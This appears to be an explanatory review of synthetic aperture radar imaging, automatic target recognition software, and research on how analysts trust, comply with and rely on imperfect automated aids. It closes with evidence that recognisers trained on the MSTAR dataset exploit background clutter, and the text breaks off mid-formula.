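# Trust and compliance with automated aids when identifying military targets in synthetic aperture radar images

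## How radar images are made and how software searches them

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried by aircraft and satellites, combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It works by day or night and in bad weather because it supplies its own illumination, at wavelengths that pass through cloud. Armed forces use it to search for tanks, missile launchers and other equipment. The images cover large areas and take training to read, so analysts often work with automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and names their type, or with simpler software that only marks places where a target may be (cueing).

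Both kinds of software make mistakes, and an analyst who accepts every mark passes those mistakes on. Ignoring the marks means losing any help they offer. Since at least 1980, researchers have run experiments on how people handle such aids. The results depend a good deal on what the images look like and which errors the software makes.

### From echoes to an image

A SAR points to one side of its flight path, transmits hundreds or thousands of pulses a second and records the echoes. One axis of the image is range, the distance from the radar along the line of sight. The other is cross-range, also called azimuth, which is position along the flight path.

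In range, the radar separates objects by timing. An echo from a more distant object arrives later, and two objects show up as two if their echoes do not overlap. The smallest separation is

δr = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. A resolution of 1 metre takes a bandwidth of 150 megahertz, and 0.3 metres takes 500.

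Fine resolution is harder to achieve in cross-range. An antenna of length d, working at wavelength λ, produces a beam about λ/d radians wide. Echoes from everything in the beam at the same range arrive together. In *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues (2013) give a typical case in which a 3-metre antenna working at a wavelength of 3 centimetres produces a beam 0.01 radians wide, which is 50 metres across at a distance of 5 kilometres. A row of parked tanks would merge into one blot. A longer antenna would narrow the beam, but Natural Resources Canada's *Viewing Geometry and Spatial Resolution* puts the usual limit on antenna length at one to two metres on aircraft and 10 to 15 metres on satellites.

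The synthetic aperture gets round this limit by using the aircraft's own motion. Any given point on the ground stays in the beam while the aircraft flies a distance L = λr/d, where r is the range. In the example that distance is also 50 metres. A processor combines all the echoes from that stretch as though a single antenna 50 metres long had received them. The effective beam is then λ/2L wide, and the cross-range resolution becomes

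δa = r × λ/2L = d/2

or 1.5 metres for the 3-metre antenna, instead of 50. The range has cancelled out, so a satellite with the same antenna gets the same resolution as the aircraft. The formula also implies that a shorter antenna gives a finer image. That looks wrong until one remembers that a short antenna has a wide beam, and a wide beam keeps each point illuminated for longer. Radars that need still more detail can turn the beam to hold it on one patch as they fly past (spotlight mode), which lengthens L.

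The combination works because the radar records the phase of each echo (its position in the wave cycle) as well as its strength. As the aircraft passes a point, the distance to that point shrinks and then grows, roughly as r + v²t²/2r, where r is now the distance at closest approach, v the aircraft's speed and t the time before or after that moment. The phase changes with the distance, so it follows the same parabola. The processor can calculate this curve in advance for every point on the ground and match the recorded echoes against it. Echoes from that point add up, while echoes from elsewhere largely cancel. A person cannot recognise anything in the data until this processing is complete. *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?*, by Doerry and Dickey, describes the same process in terms of the Doppler effect, since points ahead of the aircraft return a slightly higher frequency and points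 behind it a slightly lower one.

### Why the image does not look like a photograph

Brightness in a SAR image measures how much of the pulse came back to the antenna. A smooth, flat surface such as a road reflects the pulse away and looks dark. Metal corners send it straight back and look bright. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) traces a bright spot in its image of an army truck to one corner of the cargo bed, where two walls and the floor meet. A vehicle tends to appear as a cluster of such points, with little of the outline that people expect from photographs.

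The image also has a graininess that engineers call speckle. Each resolution cell, the smallest patch that the radar can separate, usually contains many small reflecting surfaces, and their echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact distances from the radar. Two neighbouring cells of the same grass can therefore differ sharply in brightness. More transmitter power does not reduce speckle, because speckle grows with the signal. Averaging several versions of the scene smooths it but lowers the resolution.

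Height causes other distortions, because the radar sorts everything by distance. If the top of a tall object is closer to the antenna than its base, the top's echo arrives first and the object appears to lean toward the radar, over the ground in front of it. Younis (2021) describes this effect, called layover, as an inversion of the image geometry. The pulse never reaches the ground behind a tall object, so that area stays black. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* notes that these shadows contain no information about the ground they cover. Their shape can still give an analyst some idea of the object that cast them.

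A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle of view. When a tank turns by a few degrees, different corners face the radar, so some bright points vanish and others appear. Novak and colleagues gave their recognition software a separate reference image for every five degrees of rotation, 72 for each vehicle.

Even a large missile launcher may cover only a few pixels in a radar image. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) used images of a Soviet-built Scud-B launcher 43 feet 6 inches long and 10 feet 8 inches wide, or about 13.3 by 3.3 metres. The finest standard setting of the fighter radar they studied had a resolution of 8.5 feet. If each pixel is one resolution cell, the launcher is about five pixels long and a little over one wide, and covers about six. An experimental mode improved the resolution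 to what the researchers call 4 feet. Its cells actually measured 4 by 6 feet, so the launcher would cover about 19 of them, compared with 29 if they were 4 feet square.

The same test site held a German truck that resembled the ballistic missile launcher in several respects. The truck fills between three and four cells at the coarser setting and ten at the finer one. At 8.5 feet, ignoring shadows, the launcher and the truck differ in size by about three speckled cells. At the 0.3-metre resolution of Novak and colleagues' best images, the launcher would fill nearly 480 cells.

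### The recognition chain

Software was brought into this work because of the volume of imagery. In the 1990s the United States was developing the Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone whose radar would cover 140,000 square kilometres in a day at 1-metre resolution. Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, put the resulting stream at three million pixels a second. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, responded with a project called Semi-Automated IMINT Processing, or SAIP (IMINT is image intelligence). Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led much of the work. SAIP is a clear example of the classic chain, in which tests that need little computation run first on all the imagery and more demanding tests run later on the little that remains.

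The chain opens with a detector that looks for pixels brighter than their surroundings. A fixed threshold would serve badly here, since a line of trees returns far more energy than a sandy field, and a setting low enough to find a vehicle in the field would flag half the trees. The detector instead computes the average brightness μ and the standard deviation σ of the pixels around each point, and flags a pixel of brightness x if

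(x − μ) / σ > K

with K fixed in advance. The threshold thus rises in bright, uneven terrain and falls in dark, even terrain. The aim is to produce false detections at the same rate everywhere, and engineers call the method a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector. In an earlier Lincoln Laboratory system, Novak (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, saved computing time by running this step at a resolution of 1 metre, although the images had a resolution of 1 foot.

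The rate varies in practice, although it is called constant. Sisterson and colleagues found an average of 170 false detections per square kilometre at this stage, and the number varied from place to place much more than chance would produce. With one setting for all their flights, See and colleagues got between 0 and 51 detections per image.

Next the software groups neighbouring bright pixels into objects about the size of a vehicle, estimates the centre of each and cuts out a small image around it. A module called the discriminator then measures properties such as the object's diameter and how its bright pixels are spread, and compares them with values typical of vehicles. The full SAIP design added terrain data, a comparison with earlier images of the same place and a search for groupings that match known military formations.

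This step has to remove clutter, which consists of radar returns from the background that hide targets or resemble them. According to Kreithen (1993), in *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, an ideal discriminator would reject all natural clutter and pass on only man-made objects. The amount of vegetation does not reliably predict how difficult this is. See and colleagues used three sites and rated clutter worst at the one with low bushes and scattered young pines, ahead of a road beside a solid line of trees up to 40 feet high. The scattered trees and scrub produced separate returns and shadows across the whole scene.

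The last step is a classifier, which compares each remaining object with stored examples, called templates. The SAIP library held 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types. For every template, the software subtracts the stored image from the new one pixel by pixel and averages the squared differences, so a smaller average means a closer match. It converts the best match over all viewing angles into a confidence value for that vehicle type, and labels an object "unknown" if nothing matches well enough. Trying every type, angle and small shift in position would take 450,000 comparisons per object. SAIP therefore made a rough first pass to pick the five most likely types and estimate which way the vehicle pointed, which cut the second pass to 7,290 comparisons. It still had to try each heading in both directions, because many vehicles look nearly the same from front and back.

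The "unknown" label is for confusers, objects that look like the target in the image but are something else. The German truck was deliberately chosen as a confuser. See and colleagues note that it had the same number of axles and the same engine position as the launcher, and was close to it in size. Novak and colleagues tested their classifier on two American vehicles, a Humvee and a cargo truck, that it should have labeled "unknown" because the library had no templates for them.

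They also measured the whole chain, on 1,528 images of military vehicles and about 30 square kilometres of background at 1-metre resolution.

| After this stage | Share of targets still in the chain | False alarms per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR detector | 95% | 30 |
| Discriminator | 90% | about 1 |
| Classifier | 80% | about 0.1 |

Such a chain is meant to remove false objects, and the right-hand column shows their number falling from 905 at the start to three. The middle column shows that each stage also drops some real targets, which later stages cannot recover.

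Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which features matter, have since taken over parts of the chain, mostly toward the end. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used six networks as classifiers in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). The networks had trained on simulated images of ten types of military vehicle, and they named between 87 and 94 percent of real images correctly. Another Sandia system, described in Erteza's *SIS-AOP* (2021), uses a network in the middle of the chain. A conventional first stage marks anything resembling a vehicle, and the network then removes false alarms. It cut them tenfold in easy scenes and a hundredfold in the worst. Erteza lists bushes, dirt mounds, rock edges and buildings among the things that look like vehicles. The system names an object only when the quality of the result supports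 a name, so its users will sometimes see an object marked but not named.

The change from template matching to neural networks makes results harder for an analyst to check. SAIP could display the best-matching template next to the new image, so an analyst could compare the two by eye. A network stores no such examples to display. Researchers can map the pixels that most influenced its output, but Bauer and colleagues advise caution because some of these maps reveal little about how the network produced that output.

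### Detecting, classifying, identifying

Detection, classification and identification are separate tasks, and an aid may be good at one and useless at another. Detection is the decision that something of interest is at a certain place. Classification assigns it to a type, such as T-72 tank or Scud launcher. Identification establishes which particular vehicle or unit it is or, in combat identification, whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Usage varies, and Erteza uses "identification" for naming the type. The SAIP tests included three T-72s, one with fuel drums on the back and one without side skirts. The correct answer for all three was "T72", which gives the type but not which tank it is or whose.

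The aid that See and colleagues tested only detected objects, by putting boxes around the most conspicuous ones. Its designers had planned a classifier, but there were too few images to train it.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Any yes-or-no decision about a target, whether made by a person or a program, has one of four outcomes. If a target is present, answering "target" is a hit and "no target" is a miss. If no target is present, answering "target" is a false alarm and "no target" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of cases with a target that are answered "target", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for cases without one. In a search over open country, nobody can count the cases without a target because nearly every patch of ground is one, so engineers report false alarms per square kilometre instead.

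An analyst cannot tell from either rate alone how likely a particular mark is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which a target is really present. Suppose the final SAIP figures, 80 percent of targets found and 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, hold everywhere. Sisterson and colleagues assumed a dense deployment of 25 targets per square kilometre to work out how much computing power they needed. At that density, the software would make 2,000 correct marks and 10 false ones over 100 square kilometres. If the same area held a single launcher, the same software would still make 10 false marks but an average of only 0.8 correct ones, so only about 7 marks in 100 would be right.

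### What the analyst does

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, prefer the word "assisted" to "automatic" because target recognition systems generally need a person to validate their results. That person confirms or rejects the software's marks and searches for targets that the software did not mark.

SAIP gave analysts continuous blocks of imagery of about 10 square kilometres, with the software's marks as cues, and its rules required a person to examine all incoming imagery at least at low resolution. The designers considered and rejected sending analysts only the marked regions, each as a separate task, with the rest left unseen or available on request. Sisterson and colleagues say the work was divided this way because algorithms can go through large volumes in detail but handle context poorly, while people handle context well but cannot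 go through such volumes in detail.

For each marked object, an analyst could see the suggested type, the confidence value, the enlarged image and the matching templates, and could then change or delete the entry. The analyst could also add objects the software had missed. Scenes that seemed to contain high-priority targets went to the front of the queue.

A new image arrived about once a minute, so each of two analysts had two minutes per scene on average, although the system stored the backlog if someone needed longer. Flights over exercises in 1997 kept to about this pace, producing 1,529 batches of images in just under 24 hours of collection. According to Novak and colleagues, seven analysts and a supervisor had needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and SAIP was intended to let two analysts and a supervisor produce one within five.

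An analyst can fairly easily check the marks in two minutes, since at the error rates in the table a scene of 10 square kilometres contains one false mark on average. Searching for missed targets is harder to fit into that time, because the scene contains ten million pixels at 1-metre resolution. The chain drops one target in five, and those targets will reach the final report only if the analyst finds them unaided.

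## What trust, compliance and reliance mean and how they are measured

An analyst with two minutes to search a scene has to decide how far to accept the software's marks and how much of the unmarked ground to check. Compliance means acting as if a target is present when the aid reports one. Reliance means acting as if there is no target when the aid reports none. Both are behaviours that an observer can count, whereas trust is an attitude that people do not always act on.

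### An attitude and two kinds of behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or machine, will help an individual reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning that they have something to lose. For example, an analyst who accepts an automated aid's false mark puts an error into the target report.

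Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. To separate these, Lee and See used a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude, which means it does not always lead to use. Operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

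People's confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on automation. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, describes work by Lee and Moray, who studied how people running a simulated orange-juice plant chose between manual and automatic control. The best predictor of their choice was the difference between their trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in their own control; trust alone did not predict it.

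Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation. The narrower distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer, who raised it as a possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

An analyst can comply with software without trusting it, for example by keeping every mark in the report because a backlog of scenes leaves no time to enlarge each marked object. An analyst can also trust the software without relying on it, for example by searching the whole scene because the rules require it. Compliance and reliance can also differ from each other. If software rarely marks anything by mistake but misses many targets, a sensible user accepts its marks and searches the rest of the scene. If it marks nearly every vehicle but also many bushes, a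 sensible user checks each mark and does not search the unmarked ground.

### When trust fits the aid

Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who lost much of the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

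Both are more likely when trust does not match what the automation can do. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. For example, a classifier might be right 95 percent of the time in open country and 60 percent near trees. An analyst whose trust barely changes between the two has poor resolution, even if that trust is about right on average. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An analyst with high functional specificity might trust the software to find vehicles but not to identify their type. One with high temporal specificity would lower that trust when the aircraft moves from desert to scrub.

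These definitions are less clear in use. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. One early study defined calibration as the relation between a system's reliability and how much people used it, whereas Lee and Moray compared the system's capability with people's trust. Lee and Moray's comparison is difficult in practice because a trust rating of five out of seven corresponds to no particular accuracy. Researchers can show that ratings rise with accuracy, but it is harder to show that a given rating is too high.

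### How people come to trust an aid

Lee and See describe three routes to trust. On the analytic route, a person estimates when the machine will succeed by observing its performance or studying how it works. For example, an analyst might count how many of the machine's marks near tree lines turned out to be vehicles. Spain calls this the most demanding route because it requires reasoning and an accurate understanding of the machine.

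The analogical route takes less effort. People trust a machine as much as they trust the category they place it in, so an analyst may trust new software because it has a good reputation or comes from a known laboratory. Lee and See cite an experiment on warnings in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted the slowing.

In the affective route, people base their trust on feelings. Spain cites a study in which the colours and text of an online bank's website influenced trust more than what the bank could do. Lee and See think that feelings affect analysis more than the reverse, and they regard trust as ultimately an emotional response.

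Much of their evidence for the analogical and affective routes comes from trust between people. They acknowledge that it may not apply to machines, because a machine has no intentions and does not care how its user sees it. Still, the three routes lead to different predictions. Someone on the analytic route should change behaviour as the aid's errors accumulate, while someone on the analogical route may continue to go by its reputation.

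### Sensitivity and criterion

To tell whether an aid has changed a person's behaviour, researchers need to separate skill from readiness to say "target". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, does this by treating the evidence in each image as a value on a scale. Images with targets have higher values on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for images with and without targets overlap. The person says "target" whenever the value exceeds a cutoff.

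Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and it is 0 for a person who cannot tell targets from other things. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff. It is 0 when the person favors neither answer, and lower when the person says "target" more readily.

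In a hypothetical example, two analysts each examine 100 images with a launcher and 100 without. The first reports a launcher in 84 of the images that contain one and 31 of those that do not. Since z(0.84) is about 1.0 and z(0.31) about −0.5, this analyst has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.25. The second reports a launcher in 69 and 16 images respectively, which gives the same d′ but a c of +0.25. Each analyst is right about 153 of the 200 images. If an aid shifted the second analyst's results to match the first's, the second analyst would find 15 more launchers but also make 15 more false reports, and would be no better at telling images with a launcher from images without one.

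### What a mark is worth

How readily a person should accept a mark depends on the chance that it is right. Bayes' rule gives that chance from the base rate, P, and the aid's own hit and false-alarm rates:

P(target | mark) = H × P / [H × P + F × (1 − P)]

A hypothetical aid marks 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of other objects. The table shows what happens when it examines 1,000 objects in two places.

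| | Half the objects are targets | One object in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets marked | 450 | 9 |
| Other objects marked | 50 | 99 |
| Share of marks that are right | 90% | about 8% |
| Targets left unmarked | 50 | 1 |
| Other objects left unmarked | 450 | 891 |
| Share of unmarked objects that are not targets | 90% | 99.9% |

The aid gives the correct answer for 900 of the 1,000 objects in both places, so it could truthfully be labeled "90 percent accurate" in either. In the first, an analyst who reported every marked object as a target would do well. In the second, the same high compliance would fill the report with false targets, although the analyst could safely leave the unmarked objects unchecked. Judging whether a compliance rate is good or bad therefore requires knowing the base rate.

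Whether to comply with a mark also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a mark has an 8 percent chance of being right, there are 11 false marks for every true one. Reporting them all makes sense only if missing a launcher is more than 11 times as bad as making a false report. That condition is easy to meet if complying only means taking a closer look, but much harder to meet if it means firing.

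Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general rule. A person who wants the best average outcome should say "target" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from something else, where

β = (1 − P)/P × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

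After an aid reports, the person should replace P with the updated probability from Bayes' rule, which gives a low cutoff after "target" and a high one after "no target".

### Reading compliance and reliance from the criterion

Counting how often people agree with an aid overstates its influence, since they would often have given the same answer without it. A better method is to measure a person's criterion three times, once without the aid, once for the cases the aid called "target" and once for the cases it called "no target". Then

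compliance = c without the aid − c after "target"

reliance = c after "no target" − c without the aid

Suppose an analyst working alone has a hit rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent, so c is 0. Among objects the aid has marked, the analyst accepts 84 percent of the real targets and 50 percent of the non-targets, so c is −0.5 and compliance is 0.5. Among unmarked objects, the analyst reports 62 percent of the real targets and 24 percent of the non-targets, so c is about +0.2 and reliance is about 0.2. Sensitivity is close to 1 throughout, so the aid has changed only the analyst's readiness to say "target". Marking an object changed that readiness more than leaving it unmarked did.

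Douer and Meyer used the difference between the two aided criteria in an experiment with 60 students at Tel Aviv University. In a simplified factory inspection task, participants judged whether a rectangle came from a longer, "defective" group or a shorter, "intact" one, while a red or green square showed the aid's classification. Four items in ten were defective. Participants earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. With these payoffs and this defect rate, the best β is 1 without an aid. With the better of the two aids (d′ = 2.3), it falls to about one-seventh after a red square and rises to about seven after a green one.

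For participants whose own d′ was 1, the best gap between the two criteria was 3.9, but their average gap was 2.0, which indicates disuse of the aid. With the aid, these participants reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the aid's alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Participants with a d′ of 2.3 came closer, with a gap of 1.1 when the best was 1.7.

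Douer and Meyer treat a wider gap as a sign of greater trust, but this inference is less certain than the measurement of the gap itself. A person might keep a low criterion after "no target" because they fear missing a target, whatever they think of the aid. Spain also warns that compliance is not a direct measure of trust.

### Do false alarms and misses do different damage?

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should have a different effect, because people who know that an aid overlooks targets have reason to keep checking when it is silent. Meyer's distinction thus suggests that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

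Bayes' rule supports this, but only roughly. If half the objects are targets and the false-alarm rate of the aid in the table rises from 10 to 40 percent, the share of its marks that are correct falls from 90 to 69 percent, while the share of its "no target" reports that are correct falls only from 90 to 86 percent. If its miss rate rises by the same amount instead, 86 percent of its marks and 69 percent of its "no target" reports are correct. Even a perfectly rational user would therefore trust both kinds of report less when either kind of error increased. Separating the two effects in a test requires an aid that makes only one kind of error.

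Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran such a test with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for failures, when its reading left a permitted range. Failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid flagged all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 percent of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

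The effects of misses matched the theory's predictions. After a true alert, people with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). But they steered worse than those with the perfect aid because they kept looking at the gauge.

The false-alarm-prone aid caused both kinds of damage. Responses to its true alerts took 1.69 seconds. The aid was always right when it stayed silent, so its users had no need to watch the gauge until an alert came. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and between 98 and 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The difference in tracking error between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group did clearly worse than the group with the perfect aid.

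Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as error-prone. They also consider that people may have checked the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. This is plausible because that aid sounded in 72 of its 80 trials, so anyone waiting through the first seconds of a trial could expect an alert. If so, checking early is not evidence that people had lost trust in the aid's silence.

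The same experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. Judged by final answers, false alarms hardly reduced compliance with true alerts. People accepted 93 percent of them, compared with 96 percent when the aid was perfect. They also accepted 35 percent of the false alerts. Only the response times show how much people checked.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that a miss-prone aid drew pilots' gaze away from their other task, while a false-alarm-prone aid delayed their response to alerts. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that experiment also drew gaze toward the raw data, although the sample was too small for a strong conclusion. Together, the two experiments support the claim about misses but not the idea that false alarms harm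 only compliance. Both used instrument gauges with alerts, and checking a gauge that has raised no alert takes far less effort than checking ten square kilometres of ground that the aid has left unmarked.

It is also unclear whether the errors affect behaviour through trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that they do, at least for false alarms and compliance. Testing such a claim requires measuring trust separately from behaviour.

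### Asking people whether they trust the aid

The most common way to measure trust is a questionnaire after the task. Spain describes how Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed one of the better-tested questionnaires in 2000. They first collected people's written descriptions of trust and distrust toward other people, toward automation and in general. Participants then rated how similar trust and distrust were, and finally compared terms in pairs. The resulting 12-item scale has one part for trust and another for distrust. Spain and two colleagues later found that the two parts measure related but distinct things, so a low distrust score does not necessarily mean high trust.

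Ten-item versions of the scale reached an internal consistency of .91 to .93, where 1 would mean that the items agree perfectly with one another. Items can agree without measuring the right thing, and Spain notes that researchers seldom test trust scales further. Different scales may also measure different kinds of trust. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that the Jian scale and a newer one by Chancey and colleagues measured distinct constructs.

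Another method is to collect a single rating after every trial, as Spain did for each piece of advice about a simulated radar image. A single item is a crude measure, but it can track changes that a questionnaire at the end would average out. Behavioural measures, such as the criterion, response time and agreement, do not depend on self-report, but they cannot distinguish a person who trusts the aid from one who is too busy to check it.

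The evidence that trust scores predict what people do is weak. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that the average correlation across people between trust in an aid and use of it was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use. Similarly, in a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

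Trust questionnaires also appear to predict reliance poorly among military personnel. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty military aviators complete four trials of a multitasking simulation with automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust technology, and the Jian scale after each trial. Neither score predicted whether they switched the automation on themselves, followed a prompt to do so or kept it running. Higher workload made them more likely to follow prompts. With 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and following a prompt to switch on automation differs from accepting a mark on an image. Still, the result agrees with the much larger body of work that Patton and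 Wickens reviewed.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a much stronger relationship between trust and acceptance of advice. Participants rated their trust after each interaction with an AI adviser. The researchers grouped the interactions by the person's latest rating and calculated how often people accepted advice at each level of trust. The correlations between trust and acceptance ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. High trust was also associated with over-reliance on the AI, and low trust with under-reliance. The method helps explain the high correlations. Participants gave their ratings immediately before the decisions the ratings were meant to predict, and the researchers pooled all users and correlated averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Average acceptance can rise steadily with trust even if one person's rating poorly predicts that person's next decision.

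Scales of general disposition predict behavior even less well. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, against 18.7 percent for the others, although complacent people would be expected to detect fewer. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, tested a popular 12-item scale of disposition to trust on data from three experiments in which a robot gave people recommendations about a series of buildings. The scale's designers had made it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do. In two of the experiments it did not usefully predict compliance. In the third, people who scored one point higher complied about 5 percent less. Whether a person followed the robot's first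 recommendation was a better predictor in all three experiments. In the third, people who followed it complied nearly 12 percent more afterward.

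## Why automatic recognition is given a human check, and what the check assumes

The main reason for having a person approve what recognition software reports is that the software is often wrong on unfamiliar, cluttered terrain. Neural networks name the right vehicle in about 99 percent of test images from MSTAR, the image set that researchers use most, but most networks score below 25 percent on newer images of such terrain. An analyst could safely accept everything from a recogniser only if it was almost never wrong. The person can only help, however, if several other conditions are also met.

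### MSTAR and SAMPLE

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the 1990s. It contains about 14,500 airborne images at a resolution of 0.3 metres. The standard test uses ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and are tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*). Both sets show the vehicles from almost every side.

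A network is therefore tested on vehicles of the same types it trained on, seen at nearly the same headings and from only two degrees lower. The ground is also similar. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the MSTAR collection covered three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them. Only two types, the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, appear in more than one variant, and the variants differ in small ways such as side skirts. A score of 99 percent shows that a network can tell ten familiar vehicle types apart on similar grassland, but very little about how it would handle the same tank among trees, from 45 degrees above the horizontal or with different equipment on the hull. More than half of studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues.

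Armed forces seldom have enough real radar images of a foreign vehicle to train a network, so engineers simulate them. The SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) dataset pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with careful simulations of the same images, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes. Bauer and colleagues trained their six networks on the simulated images.

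Camus and colleagues think SAMPLE makes the task too easy. It has no variants, and its images cover only headings from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out views from directly ahead, behind or the side. Its creators also brought the simulations close to the measurements by using detailed records of the actual vehicles, which an analyst's organisation will rarely have for an adversary's equipment. When Camus and colleagues made conditions slightly less favourable in earlier work, methods that had reached almost 95 percent on SAMPLE fell to 66 percent.

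The researchers' own simulator uses ordinary 3D models from the internet, not adjusted to match the vehicles in the test. A recogniser trained only on the resulting 21,600 images identified the vehicle correctly in 86 percent of real MSTAR images. Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the researchers also simulated 30 ground surfaces for each image, which raised the figure to 87 percent. Failing to allow for such differences in the ground could lower accuracy by more than 4 percent. The recogniser had never trained on MSTAR's own grass, so, unlike most of the networks that score 99 percent, it could not have learned which patch of grass went with which vehicle.

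### Recognition without the vehicle

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicles from MSTAR images to see how far accuracy would fall. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and then trained and tested a network on these frames. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

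The ground has no physical connection with the type of vehicle parked on it, so the link between them in the images probably comes from how the images were collected. If the grass around one vehicle was taller or wetter than the grass around another, and the training and test images share that difference, a network can identify the vehicle from the grass. The details that could confirm this are not public. Researchers have known about the problem for two decades. Shaya cites papers from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and colleagues warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

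Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks use the background when the vehicle is also present. They divided each image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), and recorded the network's score for the correct type, v, with different regions visible and faint noise in place of the others. The contribution of the clutter is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

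φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

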